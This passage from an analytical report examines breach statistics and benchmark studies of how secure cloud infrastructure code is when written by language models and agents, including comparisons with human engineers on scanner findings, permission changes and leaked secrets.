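The share falls by almost a third, although attackers have broken into 12 more organisations through a misconfiguration. In general, if the share goes from *s*₁ to *s*₂, the number of cases rises when the total grows by a factor of more than *s*₁/*s*₂. For Google's figures, that factor is 29.4 ÷ 21.0 = 1.4. If Google saw over 40% more incidents in the second half of 2025 than in the first, the number of misconfiguration incidents rose.

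Google gives these percentages without totals. The smallest totals that fit all the figures in the table are 34 incidents for the first half and 81 for the second. With those totals, misconfiguration incidents would have risen from 10 to 17 even as their share fell from 29.4% to 21%, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in three. Larger totals also fit, but the possibility that the samples were this small is a good reason not to treat the decline as established.

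Verizon's figures appear to include a real example of this effect. Verizon writes that errors caused breaches "slightly more often than last year", but their share of all breaches fell from 12% to 8%. Both can be true if "more often" refers to the number of breaches, because the 2026 dataset is the largest Verizon has analysed.

### The "customer's fault" forecast

Security companies often repeat that 95% or 99% of cloud security failures are the customer's fault. These figures are forecasts by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, not counts of actual failures. In 2015 Gartner predicted that 95% of cloud security failures through 2020 would be the customer's fault, and by 2019 its prediction was 99% through 2025. Many of those who quote the number drop the date and change "will be" to "are".

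The forecast may have been roughly accurate, but even if it was, we would still know little about who or what caused the failures. Customers are always responsible for permissions, so a public bucket is almost by definition the customer's fault, however confusing the settings were. The same would be true if a provider's own operations agent proposed an over-broad change and a hurried employee approved it. "Customer's fault" therefore includes engineers' typing errors, misleading defaults and agents' bad suggestions.

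### Whether any series identifies agents

Verizon classifies those responsible for a breach as external, internal or partner. For errors, it also lists the roles of the insiders involved, mainly developers, system administrators and ordinary users. It has no category for AI agents, so if a developer's agent exposed a database, Verizon would presumably attribute the breach to the developer. Google and Mandiant classify how attackers got in and don't record who created the weakness.

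AI appears in breach statistics mainly as a tool for attackers. IBM's 2026 study found that attackers used AI in one in four breaches, 56% more than the year before, according to Security Management's *Threat Actors Embrace AI, Helping Push the Average Cost of a Data* (2026). Verizon worked with Anthropic to analyse 793 malicious users Anthropic had acted against, and found that they mostly sought help with well-known techniques. Verizon also reports on employees who paste source code and other company data into AI services their employer has not approved. Those employees expose the data themselves, without any change to cloud settings.

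Companies are meanwhile giving agents the kind of work that could cause a misconfiguration. Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), published in September, describes organisations deploying autonomous systems that can make API calls and "optimize production configurations". The growth in agents' work also appears in Barrak and colleagues' count of pull requests. The Google and Verizon data end in 2025, before much of this growth, so they could not yet show even a large effect of agents on security this year.

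Comparing agents with people would require both an "AI agent" category in incident records and a count of the changes each group made. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that agents caused 30 of 100 exposures. If they made 10% of all changes, they caused exposures almost four times as often per change as people did. If they made 60% of the changes, their rate was less than a third of the human rate. The breach statistics include neither agents' share of exposures nor their share of changes, so they can't be used to determine whether agents are more error-prone than engineers, or whether agents have made misconfiguration more or less common overall.

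Many companies would have trouble supplying the first of those numbers. In a survey by Palo Alto Networks, 40% of organisations struggled to retrace what their AI agents had done (Pogorelec, 2026, *40% of organizations struggle to retrace AI agents' actions*). Palo Alto Networks sells cloud security software and benefits from such worries, and "struggle" could mean anything from an inconvenience to a complete lack of records. The difficulty is still plausible, because an agent may work with an engineer's own credentials, as it does through the AWS MCP Server. If the company's log records only the owner of those credentials, an investigator will conclude that the engineer opened the port.

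## Tests of infrastructure code written by language models

Breach records seldom show whether a person or an agent chose a setting. Laboratory tests avoid that problem because researchers ask a model to write a file and then examine it. In tests published in 2025 and 2026, most files broke at least one security rule. But many of those rules have little to do with exposure, and some models did far better when the prompt mentioned security.

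### From task description to score

A test starts with a task in ordinary language, such as a request for a storage bucket that keeps old versions of its files. Many researchers take their tasks from IaC-Eval, a set of 458 AWS tasks that Kon and colleagues released in 2024. The model writes a Terraform file. The researchers run Terraform's validation command on the file and sometimes also produce a plan, to confirm that Terraform could carry it out. Then they run a security scanner, usually only on the valid files, because scanners can't read badly broken ones.

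A file can look good or bad depending on how it is scored. If it breaks one of the 20 rules that apply to it, it passes 95% of its checks but fails a standard of zero findings.

IaC-Eval's own score measures whether the file does what the task asked, not whether it is secure. GPT-4 passed 19.36% of the tasks in 2024, the same year Trail of Bits found chatbots writing passwords into Terraform. *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Jouini, 2026) reports that GPT-5.4 solved 62.4% of a revised set of 186 tasks. The task sets differ, so the size of the gain is approximate, but models have clearly become much better at writing Terraform that works.

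### Seven models and three kinds of prompt

Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, tested whether Terraform files written by language models are secure. They took 17 tasks from IaC-Eval, covering AWS storage buckets, encryption keys and private networks, keeping only tasks that six language models unanimously judged relevant to security. They tested three large commercial models (Claude Opus 4, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and four smaller open models that a company can run on its own servers.

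Each task came in three versions. One didn't mention security. Another added basic guidance to encrypt data, block public access and use encrypted connections. The most detailed version listed individual Checkov and Trivy rules and the settings they require. Half of the prompts also included an example of a secure file, which made almost no difference to the security results. Each model attempted every prompt five times, producing 510 files.

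A file passed Checkov only if it broke none of the scanner's AWS rules. Trivy's standard was less strict, because a file could pass with low-severity findings. The table gives the number of passes for the commercial models and, among the small models, the best at writing valid files.

| Model | Trivy: no mention of security | Trivy: basic | Trivy: detailed | Checkov: no mention of security | Checkov: basic | Checkov: detailed | Valid files, detailed prompt |
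|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4 | 102 | 124 | 0 | 4 | 31 | 134 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 | 78 | 84 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2 | 51 | 24 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 146 |
| WizardCoder 33B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 122 |

When the prompt didn't mention security, only 11 files from all seven models passed Trivy, and only one passed Checkov. With the detailed prompt, Claude's output passed Trivy in 124 of 134 cases (93%) and Checkov in 31 (23%). The small models barely improved with either kind of guidance.

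GPT-5.4 did worse on the Trivy scanner with detailed requirements than with basic guidance. Vargas and colleagues attribute this to the model responding to the detailed requirements by adding encrypted log storage, with cross-references that Trivy could not resolve. The results by task are consistent with that explanation, since GPT-5.4 passed 20 of 24 times on three simple bucket tasks and almost never on tasks involving encryption keys or networks. If the explanation is right, some of these failures came from Trivy's difficulty with complicated files rather than from weaker security settings.

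The detailed prompt is a somewhat artificial test because it gives the model the rules the scanner will apply. An engineer who could list those rules could run the scanner instead. The basic prompt is closer to what a company might put in its standing instructions to an agent, so Claude's rise from 4 passes to 102 is probably the more useful result. Claude could write most of the settings Trivy looks for, but usually left some out unless the prompt asked for them.

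### Why valid files fail security checks

WizardCoder's files were valid 78% of the time, about as often as Gemini's, yet none passed Checkov. This is possible because most security settings in Terraform are optional. Here is a complete definition of a bucket:

```
resource "aws_s3_bucket" "reports" {
  bucket = "example-reports"
}
```

Terraform accepts this file because validation tests what the file contains, and all of it is correct. Checkov reports several findings because many scanner rules check for missing settings. Among other things, the file doesn't set up notifications when a report changes or keep a copy in another region.

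The bucket is still private, because AWS turns on Block Public Access by default. Checkov also has a rule that requires the file to set this protection explicitly. The rule is sensible, because someone could have changed the default, but breaking it doesn't mean the bucket is public.

Adding security settings can also make a file less likely to be valid. Each extra log, key or policy must refer correctly to other resources, and one wrong name makes the file invalid. Gemini produced 150 valid files without security instructions but only 106 with the detailed ones. Most of Claude's and GPT-5.4's invalid files referred to resources they had not defined, typically in complicated tasks that combined networks and encryption keys. The security scores exclude invalid files, so they are least informative about the hardest tasks.

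### How strict "zero findings" is

*Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced DPIaC-Eval, a test with 153 tasks in CloudFormation, AWS's own language for infrastructure code. The researchers tried to deploy each file the model wrote in a real AWS account, returned any errors to the model and let it try again. After these rounds of feedback, only 8.4% of the deployable files passed every Checkov rule that applied to them.

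The models behind the 8.4% figure received feedback only on formatting, schema and deployment errors, never on security findings. The figure therefore applies to code that a model has corrected until it deploys, which is also how many agents work in practice. It doesn't show that models can't repair insecure code, though Vargas and colleagues cite it alongside other work on "iterative correction".

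The same files passed 75.3% of the individual rule checks. Zhang and colleagues call the contrast surprising, but simple arithmetic can produce it. If a file must satisfy *n* rules and has the same independent chance *p* of passing each, its chance of passing them all is

P = *p*ⁿ

With *p* at 0.753 and nine rules, P is 7.8%, close to the observed 8.4%. An engineer who got each setting right 95% of the time would produce a perfect file 63% of the time with nine rules and 36% of the time with twenty. This is only a rough model, because real rules are not independent and the number that apply varies from file to file, but it shows that a large, mostly sound file can easily fail. An engineer may also break a rule on purpose, for example to avoid paying for a second copy of data that is easy to recreate.

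In *Evaluating Security Policy Compliance in Infrastructure as Code* (2026), Hase, Wang and colleagues at Mitsubishi Electric and its research laboratories gave all 458 IaC-Eval tasks to 11 models. They typically found between five and 15 violations of Checkov rules per file. Depending on the model, 72% to 77% of the violations were low severity or informational, 7% to 11% were high severity, and none were critical.

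A raw count also makes longer files look less secure. Hase and colleagues found that models that declared more resources tended to have more violations. The much older CodeLlama 7B therefore isn't necessarily safer than GPT-5.1-codex-mini, from November 2025, even though it had 2,227 violations to the newer model's 3,440. *Compared to What?* (2026) uses finding density instead and applies the same three scanners to 634 human-written files as a baseline.

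### Deployment files and application code

In *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), the security consultancy IOActive tested 27 models and coding tools on 730 tasks, covering both infrastructure code and ordinary software. The prompts did not mention security, and IOActive graded the answers with its own detection programs. Infrastructure and cloud deployment code scored 40.5% for security, against 60.8% for typical generated code. 71.8% of Terraform files were vulnerable, compared with 60.5% of Python files and 46.0% of JavaScript files. Dockerfiles, which describe how to package a program with everything it needs to run, were the worst, with 97.8% vulnerable.

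The Terraform figure is less reliable than a sample of 432 files suggests, because the files are 27 answers to each of only 16 tasks. IOActive also organised its tasks around types of vulnerability, so the rates don't measure how often everyday requests produce vulnerable code. Some of the report's totals are also inconsistent. It gives the vulnerable share of Python code as 33.7%, 43.4% and 60.5% in different places. The Terraform figure is higher than all three, so the finding that deployment files are more often vulnerable is plausible, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

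Flood also found that results varied between attempts. When 20 models answered the same prompts five times at a setting that makes output more random, 13.8% of the individual tests received a perfect score on one attempt and a zero on another. A prompt that produces a secure file once may therefore produce an insecure one the next time.

### What a security instruction changes

Flood tested nine models with no security instruction and with five kinds of security guidance. Adding only "write secure code" lowered the scores of seven models and raised those of the other two, both from Anthropic. In a summary of the research, IOActive (2026) describes such simple instructions as often ineffective or counterproductive. More specific guidance worked better for the commercial models, but the largest improvement was only 6.5 percentage points.

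These gains are far smaller than those Vargas and colleagues measured. Flood's scores cover all kinds of code, so the two studies aren't directly comparable, but the wording of the instructions probably accounts for part of the difference. Even the basic prompt in the Terraform test named specific measures that Trivy checked for, such as encryption and blocking public access, whereas "Write secure code" doesn't specify which settings are missing.

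A result from Jouini supports this interpretation. After several repair attempts, GPT-4o still had 14 files that ran correctly but broke a policy describing what the user wanted. When Jouini put the policy text in the prompt, only three such failures remained. Fourteen files is a small number, and the policies concerned the system's purpose, not its security. Still, most of these failures came from requirements that were missing from the prompt and that the model could meet once they were added.

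The software around a model also affects its score. In Flood's test, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% through OpenAI's programming interface and 78.7% inside the Codex app, OpenAI's coding tool. A set of security instructions built into the app raised this to 83.8%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 55.9% by itself and 63.4% inside Claude Code. These scores also cover all code, and Flood doesn't isolate which features of the tools made the difference. But they suggest that tests of a model by itself may underrate an agent that runs in a well-designed product. Users also don't have to remember instructions that are built in.

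### Repair from scanner output

Vargas and colleagues also returned each flagged file to the model that wrote it, with the raw output of both scanners, and asked for a new version. After this single round, Claude's pass rate on Checkov rose from 8.5% to 20.8%, Gemini's from 0.5% to 10.0% and GPT-5.4's from 0.5% to 2.8%. Some of the published gains on Trivy were much larger, but they are misleading because they cover only files that were still valid after the repair. The number of valid WizardCoder files fell from 397 to 171.

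The last column of the table corrects for this by counting files that stopped being valid as failures and by including the few files that had no findings and so needed no repair.

| Model | Trivy passes before | After repair, as published | After repair, out of all originally valid files |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 18% | 61% | 51% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 0.5% | 42% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 57% | 50% | 50% |
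| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43% | 39% | 34% |

GPT-5.4 still improved a great deal, but Claude and Gemini did worse than before. Vargas and colleagues attribute the declines to leaving out files that had already passed both scanners. That can't explain Gemini's decline, because only two of its 401 files had passed both. More likely, the attempt to fix findings broke valid files that had passed Trivy.

Several rounds of feedback worked much better in a later test. In *IaC-Guard-V*, Chauhan (2026) gave 50 faulty Terraform files from Checkov's own test collection to Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta. A repair counted as successful if the file was valid, the targeted finding was gone and no new kind of finding had appeared. Given only a general request to fix the misconfiguration, Opus succeeded on 46% of the files. When it received the scanner's results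 after each failure and had up to three attempts, it succeeded on 92%. Maverick, a cheaper and weaker model, reached 70% with feedback, which was better than Opus without it.

Naming the broken rule did not produce this gain by itself. Opus succeeded on 34% of the files when the prompt named the rule and the affected resource but the model had only one attempt. Chauhan suggests that the model focused on the named resource and missed the same fault elsewhere in the file. The strict answer format that came with this prompt may also have lowered the success rate.

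One failed repair shows the limits of grading by a single rule. Checkov had reported an unencrypted disk on a server, and Sonnet responded by removing the server's public internet address. This counted as a failure because the disk was still unencrypted, although removing the address arguably did more to prevent exposure than encryption would have. The test can also pass bad repairs, because it doesn't check whether the repaired file still works as intended. A model could pass by deleting the faulty resource.

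Repeated repair can also undo earlier progress. *Does Fixing Break Security?* (Agyekum and Santos, 2026) followed 5,968 attempts at IaC-Eval tasks by two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Mistral Large, through up to five rounds of feedback. The average share of Checkov rules passed rose from 73% to 83%, with almost all the gain in the first three rounds. But in somewhere between 3.3% and 13.8% of attempts, a rule that had passed in one round failed in the next.

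The range is wide because one rule can apply to several resources. Suppose a file defines two roles, and a repair makes one of them over-broad. The strict count leaves out this failure because the other role still passes. The loose count includes it, but also records a new failure if one role was acceptable and the other over-broad both before and after the repair. The strict count is too lenient as a measure of exposure, because an intruder needs only one over-broad role. A third of the failures in the loose count involved three rules about permissions, though some of these failures are probably false alarms.

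### How many of the failures are exposures

None of these studies reports what share of the failures in generated code would let someone reach data or systems they shouldn't. Vargas and colleagues come closest by listing the rules their models broke most often. Missing notifications for changes to a bucket accounted for 583 failures, missing copies in a second region for 534 and missing records of network traffic for 229, but none of these gives a stranger access. They also left out databases and tasks centred on roles, so their study provides little evidence about two important sources of exposure.

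The other studies don't show how common each type of fault was. In DPIaC-Eval, 55.1% of the failing files failed because of three AWS services: storage buckets, Lambda functions (small programs that AWS runs on demand) and security groups. A fault in a security group could well be an open port, but it could also be a missing description. Hase and colleagues report severity without the type of fault. In Flood's test, 49 of 54 Terraform files for cloud databases were vulnerable. The report lists databases open to the internet, weak passwords and disabled encryption among the common faults, but doesn't give the frequency of each.

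Chauhan classified faults by type in Checkov's test collection, not in model-written code. Missing encryption made up 29% of the AWS violations there and public exposure 4%. Checkov's developers wrote these files to test their rules, so the percentages mainly reflect which rules the scanner has. They still give reason to expect that a simple count of findings will reflect encryption and logging faults more than public exposure.

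In Chauhan's repair tests, feedback from the scanner improved results more for public exposure than for any other type of fault, though the sample was small. Six of the 50 faulty files left something public, and each of the three models tried to fix all six. They succeeded in three of 18 cases after a general request and in 17 of 18 with scanner feedback. Without feedback, the models fixed 83% of encryption faults. An agent without a scanner may therefore be better at adding encryption than at noticing that a system is publicly accessible.

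### Newer models

Claude Opus 4 was a year old when Vargas and colleagues tested it in May 2026. The most recent models in the studies above are Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Companies can now use Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, but no comparable paper on them appears to be available yet.

Without security instructions, GPT-5.4 scored 59.5% in Flood's test and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.2%, although GPT-5.4 is far better at programming. Greater ability therefore did little by itself to make the code secure by default. It helped more with repair. With feedback, Opus 4.6 fixed 92% of Chauhan's Terraform files and the weaker Sonnet 4.6 fixed 68%. Judging by these older results, the newest models will probably be good at fixing faults that a scanner reports. Whether they leave out fewer protections when nobody mentions security may depend on whether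 their developers trained them to include those protections.

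## Agents compared with human engineers

Most tests of generated infrastructure code have no human baseline, so they can't show whether the code is more or less secure than what an engineer would have written. Three sources from 2026 compare AI with people, but their results seem to disagree. In a laboratory test, files written by models had 3.5 times as many security findings per resource as files written by people. In pull requests on GitHub, agents broadened permissions somewhat more often than people did, but the difference may be due to chance. In 2025, commits made with the coding agent Claude Code leaked passwords and keys at about twice the usual rate.

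### One hundred tasks and 634 human files

In the laboratory test, *Compared to What?* (August 2026), Animesh Shaw gave nine models 100 tasks. Sixty were simple and involved one cloud service, and 40 combined networks, permissions, databases and monitoring. The models ranged from Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to small open ones such as Phi-3. Some ran in more than one reasoning mode, which made 12 model setups in total. Shaw instructed each model to act as a senior cloud engineer, write production-ready code and return only the code. These instructions did not mention security, although many of the tasks did.

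Four answers exceeded the length limit, which left 1,196 files. Shaw ran Checkov, Trivy and KICS on them and on 634 human-written files. The finding density here combines all three scanners, so one open port can count three times in either set of files.

Some findings are less serious than their names suggest. The sample rows in Shaw's *GenIaC SecBench* (2026), the dataset behind the paper, come from a network that Claude Opus 4.6 designed. KICS flagged the network's access lists about a dozen times for unrestricted remote desktop access, which it rated high severity. But AWS's default access list allows all traffic, and customers normally filter it with security groups. Whether an outsider could have reached a server depended on settings these findings don't cover.

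### Matching files by size

Small files have many more findings per resource than large ones, whoever writes them. Human-written files with a single resource averaged 4.51 findings per resource, and those with twenty or more averaged 1.10. One likely reason is that scanners have many rules for buckets and databases but few for the routes and attachments that make up much of a large file. Terraform also counts a bucket's encryption and versioning settings as separate resources, so adding them reduces the number of findings and increases the number of resources.

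Suppose a model writes a file for one bucket and gets five findings, while an engineer writes a network of 20 resources and gets 22.

| File | Resources | Findings | Density | Human average for that size | Ratio to that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's bucket | 1 | 5 | 5.0 | 4.51 | 1.1 |
| Engineer's network | 20 | 22 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.0 |

Both files are close to the human average for their size, although comparing their densities directly makes the model look 4.5 times worse than the engineer. Ignoring file size can also hide a difference. According to the notes in *GenIaC SecBench*, a comparison that doesn't match files by size shows no difference between models and people on the complex tasks, because the models' files there are so large.

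Shaw therefore compared generated files only with human files of similar size. Overall, the generated files had 3.5 times the density of the human files. The ratio was 4.9 for files with one resource and between 1.8 and 2.4 for the middle sizes. For files with twenty or more resources it was 1.4, a difference that could be due to chance. The ratios for individual configurations all fell between 3.21 and 3.87.

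Shaw concludes that switching to another vendor's model would not help much and that reviewers put their effort in the wrong place. They pay little attention to a five-line bucket definition because it looks obviously correct, but the gap between agents and human engineers is largest in small files.

### How solid the ratio is

The overall figure of 3.5 depends heavily on the single-resource files, because no other size group has a ratio above 2.4. The resource count is also least reliable for those files. Shaw acknowledges that the counting program missed resources in CloudFormation and Kubernetes files. It counted an average of 0.90 resources in generated CloudFormation files, although every such file must declare at least one. If the program counts only one resource in a file that has six, the file is placed in the single-resource group with the findings from all six.

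The effect may be large. If the ratio compares averages, 4.9 implies an average of about 22 findings per generated single-resource file (4.9 × 4.51). Generated Terraform averaged 4.60 findings per resource, while CloudFormation averaged 18.66 and Kubernetes 29.11, so the single-resource group probably contains many files in the two miscounted formats. Shaw warns against comparing densities between formats, but the overall ratio mixes them, since at most 836 of the 999 generated files it covers were Terraform.

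In Terraform, where the counting works best, generated files still had more findings per resource than human-written ones (4.60 against 2.75, a ratio of 1.7). The generated files had ten times as many resources on average, which should have lowered their findings per resource. The ratio for files of similar size would therefore probably be higher, but Shaw doesn't report it. Models most likely do produce more findings per resource than humans, but how many more is uncertain.

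The human-written files are also an unusual sample. They come from three public repositories. One is a collection of AWS templates, and the other two exist to evaluate models. One of those two, *IaC-Eval*, is also the source of many tasks in other tests. The people who wrote the files were mostly producing examples and reference answers, not running a company's systems. Shaw says this could bias the baseline in either direction. A minimal example may leave out optional protections, but a published template may have been written more carefully than ordinary working code.

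The human files were not written for Shaw's 100 tasks either, and some of those tasks concern Microsoft's and Google's clouds, where the scanners apply different rules. The mismatch also weakens the paper's secondary claim that models "over-generate" infrastructure. Most configurations declared between 13 and 36 resources per file on average, compared with about five in the human files, but 40 of the tasks explicitly required large systems.

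### What the tasks asked for

In 52 of the 100 tasks, the prompt specified an insecure state, such as a server with a public address and an open SSH port. Another 33 specified a protective one, such as a private bucket. The remaining 15 were neutral, describing what the system should do without specifying its security. A model that opens a port on request is following instructions, whether or not it should have objected. On the simple tasks, the prompts that specified something insecure accounted for 73% of findings.

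The first version of the paper described all the prompts as neutral. Chauhan, who ran the repair tests on Checkov's files, audited the published data and found that most prompts were not neutral. Shaw confirmed this, corrected the paper and printed two classifications of the prompts side by side, which agree on 75 of the 100 tasks. Most of the disagreements are over complex tasks that ask for both tighter and looser security, such as private connections alongside a public load balancer.

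| The prompt asked for | Ratio to human files, Shaw's classes | Generated files | Ratio to human files, Chauhan's classes | Generated files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An insecure state | 3.72 | 543 | 3.73 | 532 |
| A protective state | 2.39 | 307 | 3.38 | 362 |
| Neither | 4.01 | 149 | 2.50 | 103 |

Only the neutral tasks could show what models do by default, and their ratio drops from 4.01 to 2.50 under Chauhan's classification. There are so few of these tasks that reclassifying a handful changes the result, so Shaw makes no claim about defaults. Better classification rules might not resolve the dispute, because three security practitioners who rated a sample of the tasks agreed barely more often than chance on which ones posed a meaningful security decision.

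The gap remains when Shaw excludes every task that asked for something insecure. All configurations stay above the human baseline, by a factor of 2.40 to 3.87 under one classification and 2.48 to 4.21 under the other. But the range between configurations widens. The models may have looked so alike partly because they all complied with the same insecure requests. If so, the choice of model could matter more than Shaw concludes.

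The test also required the models to return a single block of code, so they could not add a separate warning. A code comment recommending a narrower address range would not have changed the score. In an ordinary conversation, the same model might have opened the port and explained the risk, or asked who needed to connect.

### Extended thinking

Shaw ran Claude Opus 4.6 normally, with an added instruction to reason step by step, and with Anthropic's extended thinking, in which the model works through the problem before it answers. On the simple tasks, extended thinking lowered the finding density by 13.2%, while the step-by-step instruction lowered it by 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from no effect. On the complex tasks, extended thinking lowered it by 14.2%, but that could be chance because there were only 31 pairs of files to compare. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort had no clear effect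 on either kind of task.

A 13% reduction would lower a ratio of 3.5 to about 3.0, but even that gain is uncertain. Anthropic's interface requires a more random setting when extended thinking is on, so thinking and randomness changed at the same time. Shaw also compared every pair of configurations, correcting for the large number of tests, and found no statistically significant difference between the three versions of Opus.

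The model also did very little reasoning. On simple tasks, its median reasoning was 29 tokens, or roughly 20 words, in an answer of nearly 900 tokens. On complex tasks, reasoning made up less than 1% of the output. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the effect of longer reasoning, for example if a model had to work out who could reach each resource.

### Pull requests on GitHub

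Barrak and colleagues compared agents and people in ordinary work. They collected 349,156 infrastructure pull requests opened in 49,241 public repositories between January 2025 and May 2026, and divided them by author. They used traces in the commits to identify agents working under developers' accounts.

| Author | Share of pull requests | Median lines changed | Broadened permissions |
|---|---|---|---|
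| Person (no agent trace found) | 57.1% | 71 | 9.8% |
| Agent under a developer's account | 8.0% | 302 | 14.2% |
| Openly identified agent | 3.1% | 247 | 9.5% |
| Conventional bot, such as a dependency updater | 31.8% | 26 | 0.2% |

The permission figures come from a screened set of 231,151 pull requests. A language model, GPT-6 Luna, labelled each one, and the researchers corrected the totals using a sample that one of them had coded without seeing the model's labels. They do not regard the difference between 14.2% and 9.8% as established, because it could be zero once they allow for labelling errors. The sample had only 240 pull requests for this purpose, about 60 per group, so just a handful in each group would have broadened permissions.

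Even a confirmed difference would not show that agents grant too much access. A new program needs new permissions, so a pull request that adds the narrow `report-reader` role would presumably count as broadening them. The typical pull request from an agent under a developer's account is also four times as large as a human one, which gives it more chances to include a permission change. Maintainers apparently saw little difference, since within the same repository they merged these agents' permission-broadening changes only 1.6 percentage points less often than people's, a gap that may be due to chance.

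Agents compare more favourably on other labels. Agents working under developers' accounts set out to reduce a security risk in 8.8% of their pull requests, compared with 5.4% for people, and made changes that could destroy stored data in 4.5%, compared with 8.5%. Barrak and colleagues establish neither difference, and they had only three confirmed examples of destructive changes to test that label against. The pattern would fit the idea that agents learn to avoid breaking things more readily than they learn to avoid exposing them, but it is at most a reason to look again with more data.

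A stricter comparison paired each agent's Terraform pull request with the human one closest in time from the same repository. In 2,645 pairs involving AWS, 10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of the human ones introduced at least one "sustainability smell", a sign of possible waste. In 179 pairs only the agent introduced one, and in 176 only the person did. The odds ratio, 179 divided by 176, is 1.02, with a plausible range of 0.83 to 1.25.

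That is good evidence that agents and people write similarly wasteful code, but sustainability smells are not security flaws. They include oversized servers and logs kept for too long, whereas a security scanner is more likely to flag a missing log. None of the six smells concerns a public bucket, an open port or an over-broad role. The most common smell, a lack of shared storage for Terraform's state, has some bearing on security because the state, Terraform's record of what exists, can contain passwords in plain text. Agents introduced this smell in 7.7% of their pull requests and people in 7.6%.

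### Leaked secrets

A password or key in a public repository is already exposed, and owners are often slow to replace it. In *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026), GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding such leaks, reports that more than 64% of leaked secrets that worked in 2022 still worked when retested in January 2026. Its scan of 1.94 billion public commits from 2025 found a leak rate of 1.5% overall and 3.2% for commits that named Claude Code as co-author.

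This result covers only one product, Claude Code, in one year, although SC Media's headline, *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*, applies it to AI assistants in general. That year, the rate for Claude Code fell from 31 leaked secrets per 1,000 commits in August, about 2.4 times the human rate, to 13 in December, the same as the human rate.

GitGuardian notes that the decline coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September, and suggests that the model or the way developers worked with it had improved. The users must have changed as well, since Claude Code co-authored 22 public commits in January and 2.16 million in December.

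GitGuardian's yearly and monthly figures are inconsistent. The yearly rate of 3.2% is 32 leaks per 1,000 commits, which is higher than the rate of 31 in the worst month, and a yearly average cannot exceed its worst month. The average should be well below 31, because so many of the commits were made in December, when the rate was 13. GitGuardian may have counted leaks in two different ways. "About twice" therefore roughly describes part of 2025, and the December figures are no evidence that it still applies.

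From April onwards, the average Claude Code commit had about twice as many lines as a human one. If it also leaked twice as many secrets, the rate per line was the same, so the difference per commit is not evidence of more careless code. That may not help a reviewer, who still has to find the secret in a longer change.

### First drafts and finished work

| Source | What it compares | Measure | AI relative to people |
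|---|---|---|---|
| *Compared to What?* | Models' single answers and published human files | Scanner findings per resource | 3.5 times |
| Barrak and colleagues | Agents' and people's pull requests | Share that broaden permissions | 1.4 times, not established |
| Barrak and colleagues | Matched pull requests in the same repository | Share that introduce a sustainability smell | Equal |
| GitGuardian | Claude Code commits and other public commits | Leaked secrets per commit | About 2 times in 2025, equal by December |

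These results can all be true, partly because their measures overlap so little. A storage bucket without logging adds to Shaw's count but does not broaden permissions or leak a password. A key pasted into source code would raise GitGuardian's figure but might never appear in an infrastructure file.

The ratio of 3.5 also compares first drafts by models with finished examples by humans. Shaw's models answered once, without running Terraform or seeing an error message. Only 27% to 35% of the larger models' files were valid, so most would have needed revision before they could create anything.

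Revision can change a model's results a great deal, as scanner feedback did in Chauhan's repair tests. By the time a change reaches a pull request, an agent has often run commands and corrected its errors, and a developer may have read the result. Barrak and colleagues found that maintainers merged 86.6% of the pull requests that developers opened with work by GitHub's Copilot agent, compared with 70.3% of those the agent opened itself. Developers may have chosen not to submit the agent's weaker attempts.

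Review may catch fewer exposures than errors, because an unnecessary permission doesn't make anything fail. The difference between drafts and finished work could therefore explain much of the gap in overall findings, even if review leaves the most dangerous ones in place. To test this, researchers would have to scan the same agent's work before and after review and count the exposures separately.

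### Who uses agents, and for what

Every model in Shaw's test received the same tasks, but developers on GitHub decide when to use an agent, and those who do may differ from those who don't. In its press release, GitGuardian (2026) points out that AI tools let people without formal training build applications, and that these users may overlook a warning or tell the tool to include a password. GitGuardian also reports that more than half of the developers active on public GitHub in 2025 made their first commit that year. A beginner who leaked a key while using an agent might have leaked it without one, or might never have written the program.

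The choice of task can also create an apparent difference between equally careful authors. In the matched pull requests, both agents and people introduced a sustainability smell about 40% of the time when they created new infrastructure, and far less often when they changed what was already there. Openly identified agents create new infrastructure in 34.0% of their pull requests and people in 21.4%. Suppose that everyone introduces a smell in 40% of creations and 4% of other changes:

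- Agents: 0.34 × 40% + 0.66 × 4% = 16.2%
- People: 0.214 × 40% + 0.786 × 4% = 11.7%

The agents in this example look 1.4 times as bad as the human engineers, although neither group is worse at any task. Barrak and colleagues reduced this problem by matching pull requests within a repository. Neither GitGuardian's comparison nor Shaw's has a similar control for what the code's authors were trying to build.

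Hidden use of agents has the opposite effect, making the groups look more alike than they are. Some tools leave no trace in a commit, so the "human" group contains some of their work. Suppose agents broadened permissions in 20% of pull requests and people in 10%, and a quarter of the apparently human pull requests came from agents. The measured human rate would be 12.5%, and the ratio of the agent rate to the human rate would fall from 2 to 1.6. As more developers use agents, it will become harder to find purely human work on GitHub for comparison. An experiment that gives engineers and agents the same tasks would avoid the problem, and Shaw lists such a human control as a priority for future work.

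A company's total risk may depend as much on the amount of code as on its quality. If agents let a team create twice as many cloud resources with the same number of exposures per resource, the team ends up with twice as many exposures. Leaked secrets have followed a similar pattern. According to GitGuardian, public commits on GitHub rose by 43% between 2024 and 2025, and newly leaked secrets rose by 34%. The average commit became slightly less likely to leak a secret, but 2025 still had the largest increase in leaks that GitGuardian has recorded.

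## Experiments on how much permission agents take and grant

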